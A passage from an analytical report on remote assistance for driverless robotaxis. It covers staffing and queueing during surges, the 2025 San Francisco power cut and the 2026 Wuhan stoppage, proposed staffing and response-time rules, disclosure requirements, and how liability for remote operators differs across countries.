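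A fuller understanding takes much longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was moving compared with their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

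The time an assistant needs therefore depends on the question. A glance may be enough to spot an object in the road, but an assistant deciding whether a car can safely pull out between moving vehicles also needs to know their speeds. None of these participants were remote assistants, who have training and can rewind the video. But real streets are more confusing than an animated road, and an assistant who has just helped a car in Phoenix may need a moment to adjust to one in San Francisco.

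Bainbridge wrote that operators in some industrial plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote assistant has no such time to prepare, and companies have a reason to want quick answers, because a person who takes 15 seconds can handle twice as many requests as one who takes 30. Motional and Waymo both use speed as one measure of their assistants' performance.

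### What Waymo's staffing figures mean

The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant overstates how many cars were driving. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars covered more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If we assume that cars averaged 15 mph while driving, about 1,600 were on the road at any moment, or 23 per assistant. The ratio would be 34 per assistant at 10 mph and 17 at 20 mph. It would have been higher at busy times, unless Waymo also had more assistants on duty.

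Only part of the team can handle some requests. Waymo's Event Response Team handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. All its members work in the United States, as do about half of Waymo's remote assistants. If the 70 people on duty are split the same way, at most about 35 of them could deal with a crash or a police officer's call.

Waymo has grown since then. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May. With 70 assistants, that would be about 57 vehicles each, but Waymo may well have hired more people and has not published a newer staffing figure. It also does not disclose its exact fleet size or how many vehicles are in service (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026).

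The number of requests for help matters more than the number of vehicles. Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves, so requests do not rise in proportion to the miles driven. This is plausible, since Motional's vehicles also learned to handle obstacles that used to require help. But expanding into unfamiliar places makes requests more frequent. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how cars in 15 American cities keep meeting situations they are not prepared for. Waymo treats its request rate as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger.

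### A queue on a normal day and a bad one

An invented example shows why a team can cope easily on most days and then fail completely. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need one human answer an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The work per hour is

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours

so it would keep 8.3 people busy all the time. If 12 people are on duty, they are busy 69% of the time.

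The spare time is necessary because requests arrive at random. With 12 people, about 18% of requests would have to wait, usually for less than ten seconds. With nine people, who could in theory still do all the work, the average wait would rise from just over one second to 34 seconds. (These waiting times come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that some answers take much longer than others.)

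Now suppose a citywide event causes every vehicle to need ten answers an hour. Twelve people can give 1,440 answers an hour, but 10,000 requests arrive, so the backlog grows by 8,560 an hour. A car that joins the queue after one hour would wait almost six hours. Even if requests then returned to normal, the team would need more than 19 hours to clear the backlog, because it can handle only 440 more requests an hour than it normally receives.

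| People on duty | Requests an hour | Share of time busy | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 69% | Average wait of just over a second |
| 9 | 1,000 | 93% | Average wait of 34 seconds |
| 12 | 10,000 | 100% | Backlog grows by 8,560 an hour |
| 200 | 10,000 | 42% | Almost nobody waits |
| 200 | 1,000 | 4% | Almost nobody waits, and staff have very little to do |

In practice, many requests would lapse, as most of those from Waymo's cars do. But fewer may lapse during a widespread problem, when the team most needs them to, because cars may stay uncertain for as long as traffic is jammed or a signal is dark.

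A queue of requests can also make itself longer. A car waiting for an answer in a traffic lane obstructs the cars behind it, which may then request help too. An assistant also has to spend longer on each request when the surrounding streets are full of stationary vehicles.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars requested so many confirmation checks that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

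Some of the 7,000 crossings may also be among the 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, since a car that waited five minutes for an answer and then crossed would count towards both. Waymo's figure therefore shows that the cars often got through, but they may still have delayed people.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve stranded Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times, and that first responders moved at least two of them. At least three vehicles obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

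The emergency hotline failed at the same time. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, according to the California State Assembly. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says the dispatchers spent almost three hours on these calls while the city's 911 line was receiving 40% more calls than usual. Waymo later told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to first responders. A separate hotline number is of limited use if the same overloaded staff handle the calls.

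According to a post by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have had to move particular cars first to free the rest. An assistant who takes the next request in the pool sees only one car at a time and may not notice this. Somebody needs to look at the whole street and decide which cars to move first.

Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. Taking the cars off the streets helped more than extra assistants could have at that point, because it reduced the number of cars that might request help.

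Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right about the backlog, but software design and staffing are hard to separate here. Waymo had programmed its cars to request confirmation in situations they could often handle, and it had too few people to answer if many cars sent requests at once. It could have prevented the backlog by changing either.

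Waymo mainly changed the software. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It now gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first.

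These changes are sensible, but the first removes a human check because too few people were available to do it. That may be safe, since the cars crossed thousands of dark signals and an assistant's answer can be wrong. Waymo has not published figures showing whether the checks ever prevented a mistake. It also refused to tell the supervisors how many vehicles it has for each remote operator, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

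### Stoppages since the power cut

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) calls it the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

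Police said nobody was injured and blamed a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, attributes the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and says it led to several rear-end collisions. Baidu had still not explained the cause when it resumed limited service in outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

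In San Francisco, Waymo's assistants could reach the cars but had too many requests. If the portal is right about the cause in Wuhan, more assistants there could not have helped until the connection returned, and Baidu needed people on the street. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. Customer service answered within about a dozen seconds and said that staff were on their way, but the passenger eventually got out and left.

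Few companies could keep such a promise for 100 cars at once. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they would take more than three hours to clear them all. In June, Chinese officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard that would require an automated driving system to manage by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This addresses the cause of the problem, because a car that can leave the traffic lane by itself does not urgently need an assistant or a crew.

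Waymo has had further stoppages that remote answers could not resolve. In July 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic in San Francisco and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the city and at least two Waymo cars blocked traffic (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day and again five days later, before the next storm arrived.

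Pausing early is an effective way to avoid overloading staff, but only for events a company can forecast. Zoox uses a more general method, according to its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Even this takes time, because the company cannot immediately withdraw a car that is carrying a passenger.

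### Fixed ratios or response times

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Regulators could set a minimum ratio of staff to vehicles or a maximum response time. The May 2026 version of California's SB 1246 did both, with at least one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles.

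A fixed ratio is easy to check because an inspector can count the vehicles in service and the people at their desks without interpreting a company's own statistics. It also provides spare capacity before anything goes wrong. In the invented example, one person for every five vehicles would mean 200 people for 1,000 cars, enough to handle ten times the usual requests with almost no waiting.

On a normal day, however, those 200 people would be busy only 4% of the time. They would be expensive and get very little practice. If a company asked them to watch the road the rest of the time, they would face Mackworth's problem with five cars each. The ratio also stays the same when the software improves, so a company whose cars rarely need help would need as many people as one whose cars need it constantly.

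No ratio of assistants to vehicles guarantees that help will arrive. Even two hundred assistants could not have moved the cars in Wuhan if the connection was down, or the cars in San Francisco that had flat batteries.

Response-time rules come closer to what people on the street need. According to a legislative analysis of SB 1246, the same version of the bill gave companies five minutes to move an obstructing vehicle that could still drive and 30 minutes to move one that needed a crew or a tow truck. A company could meet these limits with more staff, better software or fewer cars.

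A rule about answering calls is weaker than one about moving cars. The passenger in Wuhan got through within seconds, but nobody came. A strict time limit on answers could also encourage assistants to respond before they understand the scene.

A company can meet a response-time target on average even if its technicians are late on the worst days. The bill required technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. Suppose a company sends out technicians 20 times a day and regulators assess it over a year. If the technicians were late to all 63 vehicles that people retrieved after the power cut, but on time for every other incident, the company would still have met the 20-minute limit more than 99% of the time.

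Response times therefore seem the better basis for regulating remote assistants, provided that the limits apply during a surge and the time is counted until the car moves. Regulators could also require companies to simulate a surge and limit the number of cars in service to what their staff could handle. In the invented example, 12 people could support only 144 cars that each needed ten answers an hour. The company could hire more people, reduce the number of requests or show that it can take cars off the road quickly enough. California's DMV can already reduce a company's daily fleet in a particular area, though in response to problems rather than as a routine condition.

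A fixed ratio makes more sense if a company relies on people to watch its cars continuously, because an overlooked hazard can't wait in a queue for a few seconds the way a request can. Regulators would have to set the ratio by testing how many hazards people notice when watching one, two or five vehicles, and how much worse they do after half an hour. The Tempe crash suggests that even a limit of one vehicle per person doesn't guarantee safety.

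## What companies must disclose about monitoring and remote help

A regulator can enforce a limit on response times only if it knows how long responses take. The California DMV now requires companies to describe their remote operations in some detail before they run driverless cars. Passengers have a right to much less information, and the public depends mostly on what companies choose to publish. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how often their remote staff intervene, none of them gave a figure.

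### What California's regulator receives

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a driverless testing permit to describe how it will continuously monitor the vehicle and its communication link, and what type of data it will monitor. The DMV's current rules date from 28 April 2026, and the California State Assembly calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

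The rules do not specify any data that every company must monitor. A company could comply by listing position, battery charge and signal strength, with or without live camera pictures. The description still lets the department see whether anyone at the company watches the road or only the vehicle's condition.

Companies must also describe and photograph the equipment their remote staff use, such as screens, joysticks or steering wheels. If a company says it never drives remotely, a photograph of pedals would be a reason to question that claim but would not disprove it, because Shi and colleagues' criterion for remote driving does not depend on the equipment.

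Most of the detail belongs in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must cover remote operations. The company must summarise what triggers a request for help, the criteria for starting remote assistance and the response times. It must list the data that assistants receive, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and explain how the data helps them understand the situation. It must also describe staff training and report latency. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the same information for commercial service.

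A company must report both average and maximum latency, but the rules do not specify which kind of response time to report or when measurement should start and end. One company could measure the time until an assistant opens a request, and another the time until the car receives an answer. An average of a few seconds would also not show a backlog like the one in San Francisco in December 2025.

A separate clause on staffing requires the company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. The description may not include the number of people on duty. If the method uses only the average number of requests, the department could notice before the next power cut that it makes no allowance for a surge.

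These descriptions can go out of date. A company submits its safety case when it first applies for a testing permit, when it renews the permit after two years, and when it makes certain changes, such as driving in a new area or at new hours. A rise in how often the cars request help is not one of those changes.

The California Public Utilities Commission has its own requirements for robotaxi services, which the DMV's new rules left unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

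### Monthly reports of stranded vehicles

Every company with a driverless testing permit must also report its vehicle immobilisations to the department each month, even if there were none. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

Besides the details described earlier, such as how long the vehicle stood in the lane, the company must give its location to within about 11 metres and state how it left the lane. The options include a remote driver, a command from a remote assistant, a first responder, an employee sent to the scene and a tow truck. A year of these reports could show how often remote help failed and who moved the vehicle instead. Companies also report their driverless test miles every month, so the department can calculate a rate per mile.

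A company that rescued stuck cars by remote driving, as Tesla may do in Texas, would have to report each case where the car had stopped in an active lane and could not continue. These reports could reveal some remote driving that the company would not otherwise disclose.

However, one of the reporting options does not fit the definition of an immobilisation, which requires that somebody retrieve or drive the vehicle. Companies can select "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as the way the vehicle left the lane, but read literally, the definition excludes cases where a command is enough to get the vehicle moving. Unless the department clarifies this, companies will probably differ on whether to report such cases.

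The testing rules also require monthly reports on system failures, miles driven and hard braking, but these reports do not include the number of requests for help. The department can therefore know how a request works without knowing whether a car sends one every five miles or every 500. It can demand information about particular incidents and can suspend or revoke the permit of a company that does not respond.

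### What a company may keep confidential

A company that submits an application or other data to the DMV must also provide a version with confidential business information redacted. It must identify what it considers confidential and justify each redaction. The department keeps the full version, and the public may be able to obtain the redacted one under the California Public Records Act.

Confidential business information includes trade secrets. California law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A company could claim that almost any detail of its remote operations meets this definition, including response times and staffing methods. The California DMV does not list any facts about remote assistance that must always stay public in these submissions, so public disclosure depends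 heavily on how critically its officials examine companies' justifications for confidentiality.

Companies must publish one document that describes their remote staff, the First Responder Interaction Plan, which explains to police, firefighters and ambulance crews how to deal with the vehicle. It must include the staff's roles and responsibilities, the services they provide and their hours of operation. Companies do not have to include how often staff carry out these duties.

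### What passengers learn

The DMV's testing rules require a company to tell passengers who do not work for it what personal information it may collect about them and how it will use that information. The rules do not require the company to tell these passengers that a person may be watching or listening.

A company could comply by writing that it records video in the cabin, without mentioning that an employee can watch it live. The definition of personal information also excludes anything necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle. If a remote employee looked into the cabin because a passenger had stopped responding, the company could argue that the video was necessary for safety and that the notice did not need to cover it. A visual indicator in the cabin must show when the automated driving system is engaged, but passengers get no such signal when a remote employee connects.

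For commercial service, the company must file a copy of a separate written disclosure with its permit application.

Companies differ in what their remote staff can see and hear. In the letters to Markey, Motional says its staff have no access to cameras, other sensors or sound inside the cabin. Tesla's staff can talk with passengers who request help. Waymo's assistants check whether cars are empty or clean, so they can presumably see inside. Zoox says its staff have no access to riders' personal information, although they can see and hear what the driving system does.

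May Mobility says it does not keep the raw data streamed to its assistants once a session ends. But it records the assistants' screens during their shifts for training and to improve its operations. Those recordings presumably include the images the assistants saw, so a passenger or pedestrian who read only the first statement could wrongly conclude that the company keeps no images of them.

People outside the car have even less protection. Remote staff see pedestrians and cyclists through the exterior cameras, but the DMV's definition covers only information linked to passengers or to the vehicle's owner or lessee, so this rule does not require companies to notify people in the street.

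A company could easily tell passengers before a trip when staff may see or hear them. This would also help in an emergency, because passengers who know that nobody is watching the cabin will know to press the help button.

### Seven companies and fourteen questions

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Among other things, he asked how often remote sessions take place, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. Aurora and Waymo replied two weeks later, and Tesla replied last, on 26 March. According to Markey's office, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

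The companies declined in different ways to say how often their vehicles receive remote help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its approach. May Mobility said its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that numbers without a standard definition could mislead people. Nuro said that disclosing details about its operations could create security vulnerabilities or reveal proprietary information. Motional described how the reasons for its remote interactions had changed since 2022, but did not say how many there were. Tesla did not address the question, but stated near the end of its letter that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Zoox explained when its vehicles request help but gave no number.

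Waymo gave the fullest explanation. It keeps detailed figures on requests for remote help by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing, but regards them as trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests is not material to judging its system's performance, because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo treated the details as confidential and did not mention the school bus in Austin in its letter, although the remote assistant had given the wrong answer five weeks before. The public learned about that answer from the NTSB in March. Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation face limits on what they may publish about it, which may partly explain the omission.

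Zoox referred Markey to its crash reports to NHTSA, which would show whether remote staff had played a role. Waymo and Zoox deserve credit for not asking to keep the descriptions in these reports confidential. But the reports will not include wrong answers from remote staff that do not lead to a crash, and these are probably much more common than crashes.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that companies which make bold statements about safety owe the public this information. It finds Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely. A senator's letter cannot compel an answer, so the companies risked little more than criticism by refusing. *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, reports that Markey was preparing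 a bill to require disclosure and had also asked NHTSA to examine remote assistance more closely.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise disclosed how often its workers intervened in November 2023, but only after a leak. The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with Cruise's operations, that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). Cruise's cars were already off the road by then, following the October crash.

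Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), a reprint of a CNBC story, reports the response that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, posted on Hacker News. Vogt wrote that the Times figure referred to how often cars started a session, and that the cars resolved many of these sessions before a human looked at anything. Many others were quick requests for confirmation, and some took longer because staff had to guide the car through a difficult situation. He said the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. A Cruise spokesperson later told CNBC that a session typically took place every four to five miles.

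These figures are reasonably consistent. Assuming the cars averaged 10 mph, they would have covered four to five miles in 24 to 30 minutes. Assistance for 2–4% of that time comes to about 30 to 70 seconds per session. Vogt said many sessions took only seconds, so a smaller number must have lasted several minutes.

Gizmodo quotes Vogt as saying that the rate was low enough that reducing it much further would bring no "huge cost benefit", especially as human review was useful in some situations. Someone who sees only "every four to five miles" could easily imagine a person rescuing the car several times on each trip. The 2–4% figure describes the same operation but gives a different impression.

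### How one log produces different rates

Suppose a company's cars drive 10,000 miles in a day and send 2,000 requests for help. The cars resolve 1,500 of these before anyone answers. Assistants answer the other 500, confirming the car's plan in 400 cases and changing it in 100.

Depending on how it defines remote help, the company could truthfully report one request every five miles, one answer every 20 miles or one changed plan every 100 miles.

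It can also change which of two companies looks better. The right-hand column shows the figures a second company might have if its cars drove the same distance but requested help only when they almost certainly needed it.

| What the company counts | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from cars | 2,000 (one every 5 miles) | 600 (one every 17 miles) |
| Requests that a person answered | 500 (one every 20 miles) | 500 (one every 20 miles) |
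| Answers that changed the car's plan | 100 (one every 100 miles) | 300 (one every 33 miles) |

The second company looks more than three times better than the first by number of requests, three times worse by number of changed plans, and equal by number of answers.

May Mobility is therefore right that today's figures are not comparable, but this is a reason to define them rather than keep them secret. A remote session is no harder to define than hard braking, which the DMV has already defined. Companies must report hard braking if a car loses at least 3 m/s of speed while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

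Waymo's objection that many requests never need an answer applies only to the top row of the table. Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and Waymo did not disclose that either. If "a vast majority" of requests really need no answer, publishing the percentage would support the company's case.

The trade-secret objection has some force. Figures for each city and type of request would show competitors exactly where a company's software struggles. A single figure for the whole fleet, published some months later, would reveal much less. Competitors can also work out an upper limit for themselves. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty while its cars covered roughly 24,000 miles an hour, so the assistants could have spent at most

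70 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 24,000 miles = 10.5 seconds per mile

helping the cars. The true figure must be lower, since assistants need spare time between requests and some of them also deal with crashes and police. On the same assumption of 10 mph, Cruise's 2–4% comes to about 7 to 14 seconds per mile. Waymo's published numbers therefore do not show whether its cars need much less help than Cruise's did.

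Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suspects a simpler motive for the secrecy. She told Wired that frequent interactions would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. That may be true of some companies, but frequent interactions could also come from a cautious design. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car project in its early years, defended the rate when Cruise's figures came out. Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that a few requests an hour seem bad but are not about safety and do not prevent a company from making money.

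Templeton is right that the number of requests for remote help does not measure safety, but the answers can affect safety, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

Publishing the number of help requests could even make the cars less safe. If newspapers ranked companies by that number, the easiest way for a company to improve its rank would be to program its cars to request help less often in uncertain situations. A company that had added optional checks as a precaution would look worse than one whose cars proceeded without help in those situations.

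### Figures that would measure dependence on people

Counting how often assistants change a vehicle's plan avoids much of this problem but misses some of the help that matters. When a stopped Motional vehicle proposes a plan and an assistant approves it, the plan doesn't change, but the vehicle might have stayed stopped without the approval.

To measure how much its cars depend on remote assistants, a company would have to find out what the cars do when nobody answers their requests. It could replay a sample of recorded requests in a simulator without the human answer and count how often the car continues safely and legally within, say, a minute. Waymo already has real examples, because its cars resolve most of their requests without help. The assistants are mostly a convenience if the cars manage 95% of requests this way, but the service could not run without them if the figure is 40%.

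The time people spend helping, as a share of driving time, would be a useful second figure. In the invented example, 500 answers of 30 seconds each take about 4.2 hours. Driving 10,000 miles at 15 mph takes about 667 hours, so people help for about 0.6% of the driving time. A company cannot lower this figure by merging several short sessions into one long one, as it could a count of sessions. Companies should report it for the busiest hour as well as on average, because an average would hide a surge like the one during the power cut.

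Companies should report remote driving and physical retrievals in their own counts, since in both cases a person had to move the car. California's immobilisation reports provide some of this data for test vehicles. Companies should also split all these figures between city streets and motorways, or a company could lower its rate per mile just by driving more on motorways.

Companies already have most of the necessary data. Aurora records each session from the moment an assistant opens the tool, May Mobility adds every proposal to the vehicle's log, and Waymo logs every interaction. The DMV could require a few totals from these logs in the monthly reports it already collects, and publish the totals for each company.

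Measuring safety requires a different count, the number of wrong answers that a car acted on, whether or not an incident followed. The answer about the school bus would barely change any measure of how much the cars depend on remote help, because it was one short reply among a very large number.

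## Who answers in law for what a remote operator does

No child was hurt when a Waymo car in Austin acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer and passed the school bus. If the car had hit a child, a court would have had to decide whether to hold the assistant, the company, or both responsible. The outcome would depend heavily on the country, because some countries treat a person outside the vehicle as its driver and others have created a new legal role for that person.

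### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was intended to move such vehicles from trials into regular service. The Act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres.

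*Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists what the vehicle must do to support this person. When it has stopped in a minimal risk condition, it must propose possible manoeuvres and send the data needed to judge them. It must signal in good time when it needs an approval or needs somebody to deactivate it. If the radio link breaks, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. California lets each company choose what its cars do when the link breaks.

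Most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre, deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, respond to reports about its condition, and contact the passengers once it has stopped. The law does not require the supervisor to catch a mistake that the vehicle has not detected, so a court could hardly blame them for missing one.

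If the vehicle injures someone, its keeper (the person or company that runs it) has to pay regardless of fault. The only general exception is force majeure, and according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a technical defect does not normally qualify. The injured person can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

The driver of an ordinary car is also liable unless they prove they took proper care. This presumption of fault does not apply to the technical supervisor, so anyone who sues the supervisor must prove a deliberate or negligent breach of duty. The 2021 law also requires the keeper to take out insurance that covers the supervisor, who would therefore rarely have to pay personally. How insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost is less clear, and the research service considers this the main unsolved problem.

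### Remote drivers in Germany

A separate ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), covers people who steer a vehicle from outside it and applies from December 2025 to November 2030. Remote drivers are legally the vehicle's driver while they control it or are supposed to control it, so they face the same presumption of fault as a driver in the seat. The company that operates the system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable without fault, as the law firm CMS explains in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

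A remote driver must be at least 21, work for the keeper, and have held a licence from the European Union, the European Economic Area or Switzerland for three years. They may drive only one vehicle at a time. The driver and the workstation must both be in Germany.

It may seem unfair to hold remote drivers to the standard of a seated driver when their pictures arrive late. The ordinance makes this fairer by regulating the delay. The time from camera to screen plus the time from the controls to the vehicle should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the workstation must warn the driver and display a lower maximum speed:

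adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 seconds ÷ measured delay

Where the normal limit is 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces the maximum speed to 40 km/h, so the car travels no further during the delay than it would at the normal limit. This helps with braking, but steering with delayed images is still difficult. The keeper must also train drivers to compensate for the delay and check regularly that they still drive safely.

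The keeper must store data from remote driving and provide it to people who need it to make or defend a legal claim. The data also matters to the driver, because a record of a sudden delay could show that they braked as soon as anyone could have.

### Britain's licensed companies

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places most of the responsibility on companies. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the vehicle's maker or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. Regulators can fine these companies or withdraw their permission. The vehicle's insurer compensates injured people, who don't have to prove that a human was at fault.

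Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A vehicle can still meet this definition if a remote assistant answers a request, but not if somebody watches it continuously, ready to brake. A company that assigned a person to watch its vehicles this way to make its service safer might therefore make that person a driver in law.

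In *Remote Driving: Advice to Government* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that prosecutors treat a remote driver who drives badly like any other driver. The driver should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment, and the company would face sanctions for those instead. The Law Commission also wanted to prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

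The 2024 Act did not create the separate licensing system that the Law Commission proposed for remote driving. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have everything in place in the second half of 2027.

### Japan, China and the United Nations

Since April 2023, Japan has allowed driverless services under a permit from the prefectural public safety commission. The company must appoint a supervisor who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. Japan gives this individual duties that California mostly gives to the company. The supervisor must end the automated trip if the remote monitoring equipment stops working properly, and after a crash must notify the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

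China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully automated taxis in designated areas to use remote safety officers, if there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. Liability rules vary by city. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations hold the owner or manager responsible when a vehicle without a driver causes a crash, and let them recover the compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

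The United Nations' planned regulation on automated driving systems was not in force in early December 2026. Such a regulation governs the approval of vehicle types, so it can set requirements for equipment that remote staff rely on, but national law still determines who counts as the driver and who pays after a crash. The European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles allow for a "remote intervention operator" but do not let that person drive.

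### California's two sets of rules

California has different rules for remote drivers and remote assistants. A company must identify every remote driver to the California DMV, which issues each driver a permit. The driver must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one point for traffic violations and no at-fault crash that hurt or killed anyone. A drink-driving or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies them. The company must also enrol its remote drivers in a programme that reports changes to their driving records, and assess how it will prevent fatigue.

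Remote assistants need no permit, and the rules set no conditions on their driving history. They must hold "a valid driver's license", but the rules do not specify which country must issue it, so a Philippine licence appears to be enough. They also need training and a certificate for each type of request they answer. Whether someone counts as a driver or an assistant therefore determines how closely the state examines them.

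The DMV could require a clean driving record for assistants who handle requests where their answer could send a car into danger, without making them apply for a driver's permit.

If a driverless car breaks a traffic rule in autonomous mode, a police officer can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. An incident like the one with the school bus would lead to a notice for the company rather than a ticket for the assistant, since the automated driving system was still driving. When somebody drives the car remotely, it is no longer in autonomous mode, and the DMV's definition of a driver covers anyone who drives or physically controls it, so the remote driver would presumably get the ticket.

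To test in California, a company must show that it can pay judgments of up to $5 million for deaths, injuries and property damage. The DMV's rules do not specify when an injured person can sue a remote assistant. That would depend on general negligence law, under which the employer would usually also be liable for mistakes that staff make at work. Liability could be more complicated if the assistant works for a contractor in another country.

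### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

This became more than a theoretical problem in February 2026, when Waymo disclosed at a Senate hearing that about half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. They are spread over two cities there, according to a legislative analysis of SB 1246. The rest of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan.

The analysis reports concerns that these assistants may not know California's traffic rules. Waymo replies that its staff abroad hold driving licences, and that it checks their driving records and trains them in American road rules. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A licence shows only that somebody once passed a general driving test, and being based in the United States doesn't prevent mistakes either, since the assistant who misjudged the school bus worked in Michigan. A test on local road situations would show much more about what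 an assistant knows, wherever they live.

Markey also argued that staff overseas create a security risk. Waymo points to the restrictions on what each account can do. Moving the staff to the United States would make it easier for American authorities to vet employees and to investigate one who misused their access, but it would not keep attackers out, because they can target an office in Michigan from anywhere.

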